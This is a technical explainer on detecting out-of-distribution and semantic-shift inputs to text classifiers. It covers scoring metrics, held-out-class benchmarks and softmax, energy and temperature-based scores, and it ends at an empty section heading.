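# Out-of-distribution detection for semantic shifts in text classifiers

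## What a shift in meaning is, and how a detector is scored

A text classifier sorts text into a fixed list of classes. For example, it might filter spam, mark a film review as positive or negative, file a news story under sport or politics, or route a bank customer's message to the right department. Developers build one by labelling example texts with the correct classes and adjusting a neural network until its outputs match those labels. The network then usually does well on new texts from the same source, which researchers call in-distribution (ID) because they come from the same probability distribution as the training data. Out-of-distribution (OOD) texts come from a different one, and OOD detection is the task of recognising them as they arrive.

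The task exists because a classifier of this kind can only output labels from its training. Rodrigues and Vas (2026), in *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU*, split a public set of 150 types of request to a digital assistant into two halves of 75 and trained RoBERTa, a widely used and fairly small neural network for text, on one half. It correctly classified 96.8% of requests from that half and 0% from the other, whose labels it could not output. Claude Haiku 4.5, a large language model, scored about 94% on both halves when the prompt listed the classes, but it took a median of 981 milliseconds per request, compared with 2.4 for RoBERTa, and cost 25 cents per thousand requests. The small classifier is still the sensible choice for a company with a stable list of classes and heavy traffic, but the company needs another way to detect requests that fit none of those classes.

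### How a text becomes a label

The network first converts the text $x$ into features, a long list of numbers that represents the text inside the network (another common name is an embedding). A final layer then computes one number per class from those features. These numbers, the logits, can be of any size, positive or negative. Last comes the softmax function, which turns the logits $f_1, \dots, f_K$ of the $K$ classes into probabilities:

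$$p(y=k \mid x) = \frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f_j(x)}}$$

The classifier outputs the class with the largest probability. With three classes and logits of 4, 1 and 0, the probabilities are 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%. The sum in the denominator covers only the $K$ known classes, so the probabilities add up to 100% for any text. If a bank's classifier is given a soup recipe, it still divides the full 100% among the bank's departments.

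Developers can add a class for "none of these", but then they need examples of it. Larson, Mahendran and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction*, tried this on CLINC150, the dataset that Rodrigues and Vas later split. Besides its 150 known types of request, it holds 1,200 requests that belong to none of them. With 100 of those in the training data, BERT, an older relative of RoBERTa, classified 96.9% of the known requests correctly but recognised only 40.3% of the out-of-scope ones. Lang, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Detection in NLP*, note that language allows endlessly many combinations, so nobody can collect examples of everything a classifier has not seen. They add that a small sample may bias the detector towards the few kinds of unfamiliar input it contains.

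### The detector

The usual alternative keeps the list of classes unchanged and adds a detector alongside the classifier. A detector consists of a function $s(x)$ that gives each text a score, and a threshold $\gamma$. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (Arora, Huang and He, 2021) uses the convention that a high score means the text looks familiar, so the detector flags $x$ as OOD whenever $s(x) < \gamma$. The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), which is the probability the classifier assigns to its top class. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) divides the scores that come from a classifier into those computed from its features and those computed from its logits. Other scores come from a separate language model.

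When a detector flags an input, the system can abstain, ask a person, or gather more information before it answers. Larson and colleagues give the example of a personal finance assistant that can report an account balance but also receives two requests outside its range. It mistakes the first for a known request and gives an unrelated reply. It recognises the second as out of range and gives a stock fallback reply. Larson and colleagues consider wrongly accepting a request worse than wrongly flagging one, because a wrongly accepted request gets a completely wrong answer, whereas a false alarm only prompts the user to try again or explains what the system can do. That ranking suits a chat assistant, but it is less obvious for a service in which an employee has to review every flag.

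Raising the threshold $\gamma$ catches more out-of-distribution messages but also flags more ordinary ones. Larson and colleagues chose the value that performed best on validation data, and with BERT's top probability as the score, this caught 52.3% of the out-of-scope requests. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, set it so that 95% of ID images pass. Hsu, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Generalized ODIN*, let the choice depend on the application or the performance measure in use.

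### Semantic and background features

A text can be unfamiliar in ways that bear on its label and in ways that do not. Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, separated the two by treating an input as a background component, which reflects statistics of the whole population, plus a semantic component, which holds the patterns specific to the ID data. Their illustration for text is very frequent "stop words" (such as "the" and "of") plus the words that carry content. Arora and colleagues took over the idea and tied both components to the label. They write the representation of a text as

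$$\phi(x) = [\phi_s(x);\ \phi_b(x)]$$

where $\phi_s$ stands for the semantic features and $\phi_b$ for the background features, and they impose two conditions for every label $y$:

$$p(\phi_b(x) \mid y) = p(\phi_b(x)), \qquad p(\phi_s(x) \mid y) \neq p(\phi_s(x))$$

Under the first condition, the background features are independent of the label, and under the second, the semantic features depend on it. A background shift is a change in the distribution of $\phi_b$, and a semantic shift is a change in the distribution of $\phi_s$. As an example of a background shift, Arora and colleagues describe a sentiment classifier that moves from film reviews on IMDB to book reviews on GoodReads. Words of praise such as "best" and "beautifully" stay roughly the same, while "book" replaces "movie".

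The change from "movie" to "book" is a background shift only because the classifier's task is to predict sentiment. For a classifier that sorts reviews by type of product, "movie" and "book" determine the label, and "beautifully" can vary freely. Similarly, the topic of a news article is a semantic feature for a classifier that files stories under sport or politics, but a background feature for one that judges whether the tone is favourable. Whether two collections of text differ by a semantic shift therefore depends on what the classifier is for.

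Arora and colleagues add a further assumption, that the semantic and background features are independent of each other. Bayes's rule then gives

$$p(y \mid x) \propto p(\phi_s(x) \mid y)\, p(y)$$

and the background has dropped out. Under these assumptions a pure background shift leaves the correct answer exactly where it was. (Strictly, the step needs the two sets of features to be independent within each class, which is a little more than the stated conditions guarantee.) Real text strains the assumption. "Sick" is praise on a skateboarding forum and a complaint in a restaurant review, so there the background decides what the semantic word means. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that they keep the two components disjoint for simplicity, and since both shifts often occur together, they classify a pair of datasets by whichever is more prominent. Ren and colleagues likewise concede that dividing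 an actual input into its two parts is not always easy. The split is best taken as a way of stating what a detector ought to respond to. It is not a procedure that anyone can run on a sentence.

### Four messages to a bank

Casanueva, Temčinas and colleagues (2020) released BANKING77 in *Efficient Intent Detection with Dual Sentence Encoders*. It is a dataset of 13,083 customer-service queries to an online bank, each with one of 77 labels. The labels are narrow. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for BANKING77* lists separate classes for pending, declined and reverted card payments, and none for mortgages or loans. Suppose a bank has trained a classifier on these classes and receives four (invented) messages.

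| Message | Correct class | Difference from the first message | What the detector should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Why does my card payment show as pending?" | Pending card payment | None | Accept |
| "I paid by card on Monday and the shop is still waiting for the money." | Pending card payment | Wording only | Accept |
| "Can I get a mortgage for a second home?" | None of the 77 | A kind of request absent from training | Flag |
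| "Why does my card payment show as declined?" | Declined card payment | One word, which changes the label | Accept if the classifier changes its answer; ideally flag if it does not |

A detector that measures how unusual the wording is might well flag a paraphrase that shares few words with the original, but most researchers would count that as a mistake. *COOkeD* (2025), a paper on image classifiers, treats inputs with changed appearance and unchanged classes as in-distribution (ID) because the classifier should be able to handle them. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a benchmark for image detectors, similarly describes the ideal system as one that tolerates changes that preserve the class and detects those that alter it. However, *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), a survey, notes that some researchers also want detectors to reject changed inputs whose class stays the same, because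 accuracy often falls on them.

How much a classifier's accuracy changes on new text varies a good deal. Arora and colleagues trained a sentiment classifier on short film reviews and tested it on Yelp's reviews of businesses, where its accuracy rose slightly, from 93.8% to 94.4%. They also trained a classifier on SNLI, a dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another. On MNLI, which poses the same task with text from other genres, accuracy dropped from 90.1% to 77.9%. Flagging the Yelp reviews or the MNLI pairs would have discarded mostly correct answers, though a larger share of the discarded MNLI answers would have been wrong.

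The mortgage question is a new-class input: its correct label is not among the classifier's classes, so any label the classifier gives it will be wrong. The detector should flag it, and the system should pass the customer to a person or tell them it cannot help. The question is also near-OOD, because it comes from the same domain as the training data and could turn up in the same inbox. The soup recipe is far-OOD and much easier to detect.

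The last message differs from the first by one word in eight, and that word moves it from one known class to another. A small rewrite that changes the correct label and leaves the rest of the text alone is called a counterfactual edit. If the classifier outputs "declined card payment", a flag would be a false alarm. If it still outputs "pending", a detector meant to catch wrong answers of any kind should flag the message. A detector built only to find new classes should let it through, because its class is known, even though the customer then gets the wrong help. Researchers disagree about whether such an edit counts as OOD at all.

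Pairs like this occur in the real data. Casanueva and colleagues quote one customer who wants help finding a lost card and another who has found a lost card and asks whether it still works. Both messages contain the words "my lost card", but the first belongs to the class for lost cards and the second to the class for linking an existing card. The researchers observe that the meaning of individual words will not always identify the right class. A one-word edit can also produce a message that fits none of the 77 classes, as when "Why does my card payment show as pending?" becomes "Why does my mortgage payment show as pending?" Whether an edited message belongs to another class or to none therefore depends on the list of classes, not on the size of the edit.

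### Rival uses of "semantic shift"

Many papers use "semantic shift" only for new classes. Hsu and colleagues define it as a shift to a set of labels that doesn't overlap with the training labels. Lang and colleagues describe it as a change that generally leads to a new label set, usually because new classes have appeared, and they classify changes of domain and style as non-semantic shift. In *Domain Feature Collapse*, Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025) describe it as the situation in which none of the labels the classifier can predict is correct. By these definitions, the mortgage question is a semantic shift and the "declined" message is not.

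Arora and colleagues define semantic shift more broadly, as a change in the distribution of the semantic features. New classes are one such change. They also count a set of IMDB reviews that annotators minimally edited to reverse the sentiment, although every edited review is still either positive or negative.

The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) defines semantic shift differently, as a change in the relation between input and label, $P^{\text{train}}(Y \mid X) \neq P^{\text{test}}(Y \mid X)$, even if the distribution of inputs stays the same. Its abstract connects the term to new classes, which is the more usual sense, but the formal definition is broader. If the bank decided that questions about pending payments to foreign shops now belong with currency exchange, the correct labels would change even though the messages had not. No score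 computed from the text alone can detect this, because the same text always gets the same score. The one-word edit is the reverse case, since it changed the text but not the rule that connects texts to labels. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) uses "semantic shift" for both a change in the labels that occur (label shift) and a change in how a given input should be labelled (concept shift).

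These distinctions matter when interpreting results. Excellent results on "semantic shift" in the sense of Hsu and colleagues show that a detector can find mortgage questions, but not that it can find "declined" in place of "pending", and it could not handle the reorganisation. The broad sense, a change in the features that determine the label, covers both the mortgage question and the edited word. "New-class input" and "counterfactual edit" are more exact names, and a result on one should not be treated as a result on the other.

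### AUROC and FPR95

Researchers test a detector on a mixture of texts that they already know to be ID or OOD. The most common measure of success is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of ID texts that the detector accepts against the share of OOD texts that it accepts, as the threshold varies across its whole range. The area equals the chance that a randomly chosen ID text gets a higher "in-distribution" score than a randomly chosen OOD text. Suppose three ID messages score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two OOD messages score 0.7 and 0.3. The ID message scores higher in five of the six possible ID-OOD pairs (the exception is 0.6 against 0.7), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 83%. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. A value well below 50% means that the detector systematically scores OOD texts higher than ID ones.

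AUROC does not depend on any one threshold, which makes it convenient for comparing methods but less relevant to practice, since a deployed detector has exactly one threshold. FPR95, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, measures performance at a single threshold. In Liang and colleagues' version, the threshold is set so that the detector accepts 95% of ID inputs, and FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that it also accepts, so lower is better. A detector can have a high AUROC and still accept many OOD inputs at this threshold. In one of Liang and colleagues' image experiments, the top softmax probability had an AUROC of 95.3% but an FPR95 of 34.7%, which means that the detector accepted about a third of the OOD images.

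Papers differ on whether ID or OOD inputs count as "positive", and this changes what FPR95 measures. Liang and colleagues count ID inputs as positive. Lang and colleagues report that this is the usual practice, and *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) follows it. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, count OOD inputs as positive. They set the threshold so that the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs, and their false positive rate is the share of ID inputs flagged as OOD. Arora and colleagues call the same quantity FAR95, the false alarm rate at 95% recall.

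Swapping which class counts as positive does not change AUROC, provided the score's direction is reversed too, but it can change FPR95 a lot. Suppose a detector gives 70% of OOD texts lower scores than any ID text, and gives the other 30% scores distributed exactly like those of ID texts. Its AUROC is 85% under either convention. Liang and colleagues treat ID texts as positive. A threshold that accepts 95% of ID texts also accepts 95% of the difficult 30%, so their FPR95 is 28.5%. Hendrycks and colleagues treat OOD texts as positive. To flag 95% of OOD texts, the detector must flag five-sixths of the difficult group, and therefore five-sixths of ID texts, so their FPR95 is 83%. The percentage varies as well. Hendrycks and colleagues switch to 90% for their text experiments, and Ren and colleagues use 80%. A reader comparing two such figures has to check both the percentage and which class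 is positive.

### What the figures mean for 10,000 messages

Neither measure accounts for how rare OOD messages are. Suppose the bank receives 10,000 messages, of which 500 are OOD and 9,500 are ID, and its detector has an FPR95 of 30% with ID as the positive class. The threshold accepts 95% of the ID messages and flags the other 475. It also accepts 30% of the OOD messages, so it misses 150 and flags 350. The staff see 825 alarms, of which 350, or about 42%, are correct. Among the messages passed to the classifier, the share that are OOD falls from 5% to about 1.6%.

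If the 30% came from a paper that counts OOD as positive, the detector would instead catch 475 of the day's 500 OOD messages and miss 25. It would also raise 2,850 false alarms, so about 14% of its alarms would be right.

The rarity of OOD messages can matter more than the quality of the detector. If the first convention and the 30% stay the same but only 100 of the 10,000 messages are OOD, the detector catches 70 of them and raises 495 false alarms, so about one alarm in eight is right. Better scores help only to a limited extent while the threshold stays where it is. With 500 OOD messages and an FPR95 of zero, the detector would catch all 500 but still raise 475 false alarms, because the 95% setting fixes that number in advance. Barely half of its alarms would be right. A bank with a detector that good should lower the threshold, and could then cut the false alarms while missing few or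 no OOD messages. AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve, reflects how rare OOD examples are, but only in the test set. Hendrycks and colleagues used one OOD example for every five ID examples, several times the share at this imaginary bank.

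## Test data made by holding out classes

An AUROC or FPR95 figure depends on the OOD texts in the test set as much as on the detector. Few researchers have a collection of real messages that fit none of a classifier's classes, so most make one from a labelled dataset. They choose some of its classes as known, remove every example of the others from the training data, and train the classifier on the rest. At test time they label all examples of the removed classes as OOD and check whether the detector scores them lower than examples of the known classes.

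In *Likelihood Ratios and Generative Classifiers for Unsupervised Out-of-Domain Detection*, Gangal, Arora and colleagues (2019) held out classes from SNIPS, a set of about 15,000 voice assistant commands in seven classes, such as asking for the weather or rating a book. In one version, the known classes together cover at least 75% of the training examples. Several choices of classes meet that condition, so the researchers averaged their results over five random choices.

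Holding out classes takes little effort. Known and held-out examples come from the same source, so they tend to match in length and style and differ mainly in class, which makes the held-out ones near-OOD. Larson and colleagues object that the held-out examples form a small set of coherent classes, quite different from the known ones, while real users make a wide variety of requests.

### Requests written to be out of scope

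Larson and colleagues' own dataset, CLINC150, includes out-of-scope requests that people wrote. It has 22,500 requests for 150 known classes, 150 for each class, across ten domains such as travel and banking. Its 1,200 out-of-scope requests include "how are my sports teams doing" and "what's the extended zipcode for my address". Some came from crowd workers who were trying to write a request for a known class but wrote one that fit none. The rest came from prompts on topics that Larson and colleagues found on Quora, Wikipedia and elsewhere. Only about 69% of the requests from those prompts were out of scope, so someone who knew all 150 classes had to check them.

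Gangal and colleagues took a similar approach for ROSTD, starting from an existing dataset of about 43,000 requests in 12 classes, such as setting an alarm or asking about the weather. Annotators looked at five examples of each class and wrote sensible English sentences that fit none of the classes. Two other people checked every sentence, and a third settled disagreements. The final 4,590 sentences include "fix a pot of coffee" and "What color goes well with navy blue?"

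CLINC150's out-of-scope requests can be far from the known classes. In *Are Pre-trained Transformers Robust in Intent Classification?*, Zhang, Hashimoto and colleagues (2021) read 100 of them and found four related to banking and none about credit cards, so the set is mostly far-OOD for a banking assistant.

Two harder test sets hold out classes from existing datasets. The first holds out five of the 15 classes in each of CLINC150's banking and credit card domains, all similar to the other ten. For instance, "bill due" is unknown while "bill balance" is known. The second holds out 27 Banking77 classes at random and keeps 50. In CLINC150's banking domain, RoBERTa was trained on five examples per class and rejected requests when its top probability fell below a threshold. It caught 97.0% of the original out-of-scope requests but only 78.4% of those from the held-out classes. It classified 83.8%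 of the known requests correctly in both cases, so the drop did not come from a more lenient threshold.

Tests on longer text mostly use news and encyclopedia entries. News Category has about 210,000 HuffPost headlines in some 40 classes. Arora and colleagues kept the five most frequent classes as known. They also kept the first four of the 14 classes in DBPedia, a set of Wikipedia extracts. *Fine-Tuning Deteriorates General Textual Out-of-Distribution Detection by Distorting Task-Agnostic Features* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2023) treats four classes of AG News, another collection of news stories, as known.

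### Pairing two unrelated datasets

The other common design takes the OOD texts from a different dataset. A researcher might train a classifier on 20 Newsgroups, which sorts posts to online discussion groups by topic, and use film reviews from SST-2 as the OOD texts. The two differ in subject, but the posts are also much longer, averaging 289 tokens (words or pieces of words) against 19 for the reviews, so a detector could do very well just by measuring length.

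Chen and colleagues ran one detector on both designs. It scores a text by its distance from the known classes in the features of a RoBERTa model not trained on the task.

| Known data | OOD data | Mean length in tokens, known / OOD | OOD texts accepted (FPR95, ID positive) |
|---|---|---|---|
| News Category, 5 classes | Its other classes | 30 / 29 | 90.1% |
| AG News, 4 classes | Its other classes | 23 / 21 | 87.6% |
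| CLINC150, 150 classes | Its out-of-scope requests | 8 / 9 | 73.3% |
| ROSTD, 12 classes | Its out-of-scope sentences | 7 / 7 | 31.3% |
| 20 Newsgroups, 20 classes | SST-2 and five other datasets | 289 / 10 to 48 | 0.01% |
| SST-2, 2 classes | IMDB | 19 / 230 | 0.01% |

The last row has no new class. SST-2 and IMDB both contain film reviews labelled positive or negative, yet the detector separates them almost perfectly, so it must be responding to length, style or source. With 20 Newsgroups, the subject matter also changes and may well contribute, but the score doesn't show how much. When the length and source match, as in the two news sets, the same detector accepts about nine in ten OOD texts, not far below the 95% of ID texts it accepts by design. A near-perfect score on two unrelated datasets is therefore very weak evidence that a detector can recognise a new meaning.

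Arora and colleagues leave such pairs out of their study for the more practical reason that people usually know what a system is for and seldom send it text meant for a different task.

### The bag-of-words oracle

Arora and colleagues have a baseline that shows fairly directly how much of the gap between two sets of text a detector could find from vocabulary alone. They introduced it to estimate the best score any detector could reach, and they call it an oracle. It is a logistic regression on a bag of words, so it counts the words in a text, ignores their order, and gives each word a weight for or against the text being OOD. They trained it on 80% of the test data, ID and OOD, with the correct labels, and tested it on the other 20%.

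It is not a true upper bound. On News Category the oracle had an AUROC of 72.0%, while the MSP of a classifier that had never seen an OOD example reached 78.9%. The likely reason is that headlines are short. Many words in the last fifth of the data will have turned up rarely or never in the other four-fifths, and a bag of words has no way to know that an unfamiliar word means much the same as a familiar one. RoBERTa brings that knowledge from its earlier training. The real ceiling belongs to the score

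$$s^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{ID}}(x)}{p_{\text{OOD}}(x)}$$

which no other score can beat on AUROC, but nobody knows those two probabilities for real text.

The oracle is more useful as a check on the test data. On pairs drawn from SST-2, IMDB and Yelp, which all have the same two classes, it scores between 99.8% and 100%, so a review's words alone are enough to identify its dataset. The oracle also reaches 99.6% on DBPedia's held-out classes, but that isn't a bad sign, because one would expect the words of an encyclopedia entry to reveal its class.

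### The benchmark of classical methods

*Classical Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Benchmark in Text Classification Tasks* (Baran, Baran and colleagues, 2023) compares eight detectors on both designs. All eight work on an already trained classifier and need no OOD examples. They include MSP; k-nearest neighbours (KNN), which measures how far a text's features lie from those of the most similar training texts; and ViM, which combines features with logits.

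The main test used the News Category dataset, with similar classes merged to leave 17. RoBERTa was trained on the seven largest classes, and the other ten were held out. The out-of-distribution data was grouped by how different it seemed to a human reader from headlines in the seven training classes.

| OOD data | Mean length in words (known headlines: 10) | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, KNN |
|---|---|---|---|
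| Held-out News Category classes | 10 | 74.2% | 80.1% |
| Tweets on similar topics | 30 | 74.8% | 92.9% |
| SST-2 film reviews | 10 | 84.2% | 96.4% |
| Yelp reviews | 133 | 95.3% | 99.5% |
| IMDB film reviews | 231 | 96.6% | 99.8% |
| Texts in other languages | 19 | 95.1% | 99.6% |

KNN scored 80.1% on the held-out headlines, the best of the eight methods. SST-2 was the hardest of the three review sets, which Baran and colleagues attribute to its short texts. Its reviews are about as long as the headlines, so length no longer helps distinguish them. Short texts also contain less evidence of any kind, and the benchmark cannot separate the two explanations.

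A second test shows how much easier a new-class test can be. Posts from 20 Newsgroups were divided into computers, politics and sport, with one group used for training and the others as OOD data. MSP scored between 89.8% and 95.7%, and ViM between 97.3% and 98.6%. Differences in vocabulary explain these scores better than the length confound does, since whole topics such as computers and sport share much less vocabulary than neighbouring sections of a news site. Although the politics posts are nearly twice as long as the computer posts, the computer and sports posts are almost equal in length, and ViM still scored 97.7% on sport with computers as the known group.

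Baran and colleagues also made nonsense headlines by shuffling together the words of each category. When the words came from known categories, the eight detectors had AUROCs between 50.6% and 67.6%. Baran and colleagues conclude that these classifiers still behave much like a bag of words. Their conclusion is fair, but these low scores don't show a failure to notice a new class, because the nonsense headlines keep the topic words that determine the label.

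They recommend KNN or ViM over MSP. They tested only one model, RoBERTa, and used the recommended settings from each detector's original paper. All eight methods come from work on images, so the two that did worst on the headlines, DICE and KL-Matching, might do better with tuning.

### Which classes, and how many

The choice of held-out classes can change a result by more than the difference between two detectors. Gangal and colleagues scored sentences by their probability under a language model. The standard deviation of the AUROC was 0.1 points on ROSTD, where the OOD sentences stay the same in every run, and 5.9 points on SNIPS, where each run holds out different classes. Some of the variation on SNIPS may come from its small test set of 700 sentences, but a lead of two or three points on a single SNIPS split is still very weak evidence that one detector is better than another.

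Recent benchmarks differ in how they make the choice. In *Text Meets Topology* (2025), a language model picks the held-out classes, with instructions to find either ones that resemble the known classes or ones that differ as much as possible. *OpenAutoNLU* (2026), which describes a toolkit for building text classifiers, uses four grades of OOD data:

- classes from the same broad category as the known ones
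- classes from another category of the same dataset
- texts from a different dataset
- generated gibberish

The closest grade requires a dataset that sorts its classes into categories, and many don't.

Benchmarks for anomaly detection, a closely related task, often use an abnormal class that is easy to distinguish from the others. *NLP-ADBench* (2024) makes entertainment the abnormal class in a set of BBC stories because its content differs so much from politics and business. *Text-ADBench* (2025) uses the for-sale group from 20 Newsgroups, where the adverts presumably differ from discussion posts in form as well as subject. *TAD-Bench* (2025) is more realistic in one respect, since it reduces the abnormal class to about 3% of the data.

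*Can We Ignore Labels In Out of Distribution Detection?* (2025), a paper on images, argues that even near-OOD benchmarks leave out the hardest cases, such as the same face with a different expression. An equivalent test for the bank would keep "pending card payment" as a known class and hold out "declined card payment".

The number of classes also affects the score. Arora and colleagues started with 40 known classes of News Category, and MSP's AUROC rose as they moved ten classes at a time to the OOD side. A score with four known classes of AG News is therefore hard to compare with one on the 150 classes of CLINC150.

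The standard test procedure in work on requests to assistants makes this worse. *DROID* (2025), for example, treats 25%, 50% or 75% of the classes as known, and one of its measures is F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) on the unknown class. If the test set has equal numbers of every class and 25% of the classes are known, a detector that flags every input as unknown has a precision of 75% and a recall of 100%, so its F1 is 86%. With 75% known, the same useless detector has an F1 of 40%.

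### Labels that overlap

A held-out-class test relies on the classes being distinct. Casanueva and colleagues acknowledge that some classes in Banking77 partly overlap, such as "reverted top-up" and "failed top-up". In *Label Errors in BANKING77*, Ying and Thomas (2022) automatically searched for wrong labels, first by estimating them from a classifier's predictions and then by finding very similar messages with different labels. Together, the two methods flagged more than 1,400 of the 10,003 training messages, or 14%.

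When Ying and Thomas removed the messages flagged as doubtful, a classifier's accuracy rose from 88.2% to 92.4%. Part of that gain is automatic because they also removed doubtful messages from the test data. Nobody had yet checked the flags by hand, but some of the examples are convincing. "How long will it take for me to get my card?" has the label "card arrival", while "Can you tell me how long it takes for a new card to come?" has the label "card delivery estimate".

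In Zhang and colleagues' Banking77 split, "card arrival" is a known class and "card delivery estimate" is held out. Banking77's training data includes two questions, one from each class, that mean the same thing, but a detector should accept the first and flag the second. If the test data has similar pairs, a careful human reader would also make some of the errors in a Banking77 result.

Researchers still use the original labels, partly to stay consistent with earlier work. *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (2024) mentions the criticism but keeps the labels for that reason. *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method* (2026) still uses CLINC150, Banking77 and a set of technical questions from StackOverflow, with its own training, validation and test splits.

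Papers that use the same dataset may test on different parts of it. CLINC150's standard test set has 1,000 out-of-scope requests. *Improved Out-of-Scope Intent Classification with Dual Encoding and Threshold-based Re-Classification* (2024) puts all 1,200 out-of-scope requests in the test set because its method trains on none of them. *Agentic Clustering* (2026) keeps the standard 1,000 but names two earlier papers, on grouping texts with language models, that dropped the out-of-scope requests altogether.

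## Softmax confidence: what it measures and why it misses new meanings

Most work on OOD detection starts from a number that the classifier computes anyway. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed flagging an input when its MSP is low:

$$s_{\text{MSP}}(x) = \max_k p(y=k \mid x)$$

*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits Hendrycks and Gimpel's paper with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection". Hendrycks and Gimpel did not think the softmax probability was a direct measure of confidence. When they fed random noise to a network trained on handwritten digits, its average top probability was 91%. They attributed this to the exponential function in the softmax, which turns small differences between logits into large differences in probability.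 But a detector only needs familiar inputs to score higher than unfamiliar ones. Real digits usually scored higher than the noise, so the AUROC was still 90%.

They also ran some of the first held-out-class tests on text, using very simple classifiers. With five of the 20 Newsgroups subjects held out, MSP had an AUROC of 75%. On two sets of Reuters news stories, it reached 92% and 95%. The newsgroups classifier's MSP was better at a different job: it separated right from wrong answers on the known subjects with an AUROC of 89%. (On Reuters, new subjects were slightly easier to detect than mistakes.)

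### What the softmax throws away

Suppose a bank's classifier has only three classes and produces these logits for three messages.

| Message | Logits | MSP | Maximum logit | Log-sum-exp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.0, 0.5, −1.0 | 0.964 | 4.0 | 4.04 |
| B | 1.0, −2.5, −4.0 | 0.964 | 1.0 | 1.04 |
| C | 4.0, 4.0, −1.0 | 0.498 | 4.0 | 4.70 |

Each of B's logits is 3 lower than A's. Subtracting 3 from every logit multiplies the numerator and denominator of the softmax by $e^{-3}$, which cancels, so A and B get identical probabilities. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, not on their overall level. If a logit measures the evidence for a class, A has strong evidence for the top class, while B has little evidence for the top class and even less for the other two.

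Message C has the opposite problem. It has plenty of evidence for two classes, like a question that fits both "card arrival" and "card delivery estimate". Its MSP is only about 50%, so a detector would probably flag it, although it is an ordinary message. *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2019) describes this problem in image classifiers with hundreds of classes, many of them similar, and proposes using the maximum logit instead of MSP. This raised the average AUROC from 76.0% to 85.8% for a classifier of 365 kinds of scene. The gain was only 0.14 points on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten quite distinct classes. A bank's classifier with 77 narrow classes may be more like the scene classifier, though these results are all on images.

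The last column of the table is the basis of the energy score, which Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, define as

$$E(x) = -T \log \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{f_k(x)/T}$$

With $T = 1$, the negative energy $-E(x)$ is the logarithm of the softmax denominator. It works as a soft version of the maximum logit: it is never smaller, and it exceeds the maximum by at most $\log K$. A detector flags inputs whose negative energy is low. MSP is related to it by

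$$\log s_{\text{MSP}}(x) = \max_k f_k(x) + E(x)$$

For message A, this is 4.00 − 4.04 = −0.04, the logarithm of 0.964. Familiar inputs tend to have a high maximum logit and a low energy, so their sum loses much of the information that each carries alone.

In an example from Liu and colleagues, a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 gave one of its own test images a top probability of 1.0 and a photograph of a house number 0.99, but their negative energies were 11.19 and 7.11. Across six OOD datasets, using energy instead of top probability cut the average FPR95, the share of OOD images accepted at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images, from 51.0% to 33.0%. The average AUROC, which measures the overall ranking, rose only from 90.9% to 91.9%, and on the house numbers it fell by about a point.

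Liu and colleagues also argue that energy tracks how probable an input is, because training lowers the energy of ID examples. However, standard training minimises the negative log of the correct class's softmax probability, and adding 3 to every logit of a text changes its energy but not this loss. Familiar texts often end up with higher logits, but the loss does not require it.

### Temperature

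Temperature scaling divides every logit by a number $T$ before the softmax:

$$p_T(y=k \mid x) = \frac{e^{f_k(x)/T}}{\sum_{j} e^{f_j(x)/T}}$$

A temperature $T$ above 1 makes the probabilities more even without changing the top class. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) uses it to correct overconfidence. The paper calls a classifier calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80 of every 100 predictions made with 80% confidence are right. The method chooses $T$ on held-out examples and assumes that later inputs come from the same distribution. A bank classifier that is perfectly calibrated on that distribution could therefore still be 99% confident about a mortgage question from outside it.

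Liang and colleagues instead chose $T$ to separate ID from OOD images, trying values up to 1,000. Their method, ODIN, also changes each pixel slightly in the direction that raises the top probability, which tends to rise more for ID images. In the image experiment where MSP had an FPR95 of 34.7%, ODIN's was 4.3%. The pixel step has no direct equivalent for text, because words are discrete and can't be changed by tiny amounts.

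At a very high temperature, ranking texts by their top probability is nearly the same as ranking them by

$$\max_k f_k(x) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} f_j(x)$$

This is how far the top logit is above the average logit. It is still a difference between logits, so messages A and B get equal scores at every temperature. With two classes, temperature cannot change the ranking, because the top probability always rises with the gap between the two logits. Tuning $T$ for a positive-or-negative sentiment classifier therefore does not change its AUROC.

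These alternatives help a little with detecting new classes in text. Baran and colleagues found that energy raised AUROC from 74.2% to 77.6% on held-out News Category headlines, and by between 1.2 and 5.1 points on held-out newsgroup topics. When the known and OOD texts both consisted of positive and negative reviews, but from different sites, energy did very slightly worse than MSP on all six pairs. Chen and colleagues found that the average results for MSP, temperature scaling and energy across four new-class tests were within a point of each other. Softmax discards the overall level of the logits, which accounts for part of MSP's trouble with new classes, but most of the errors remain when a score includes that level.

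### Why confidence reacts to class more than to style

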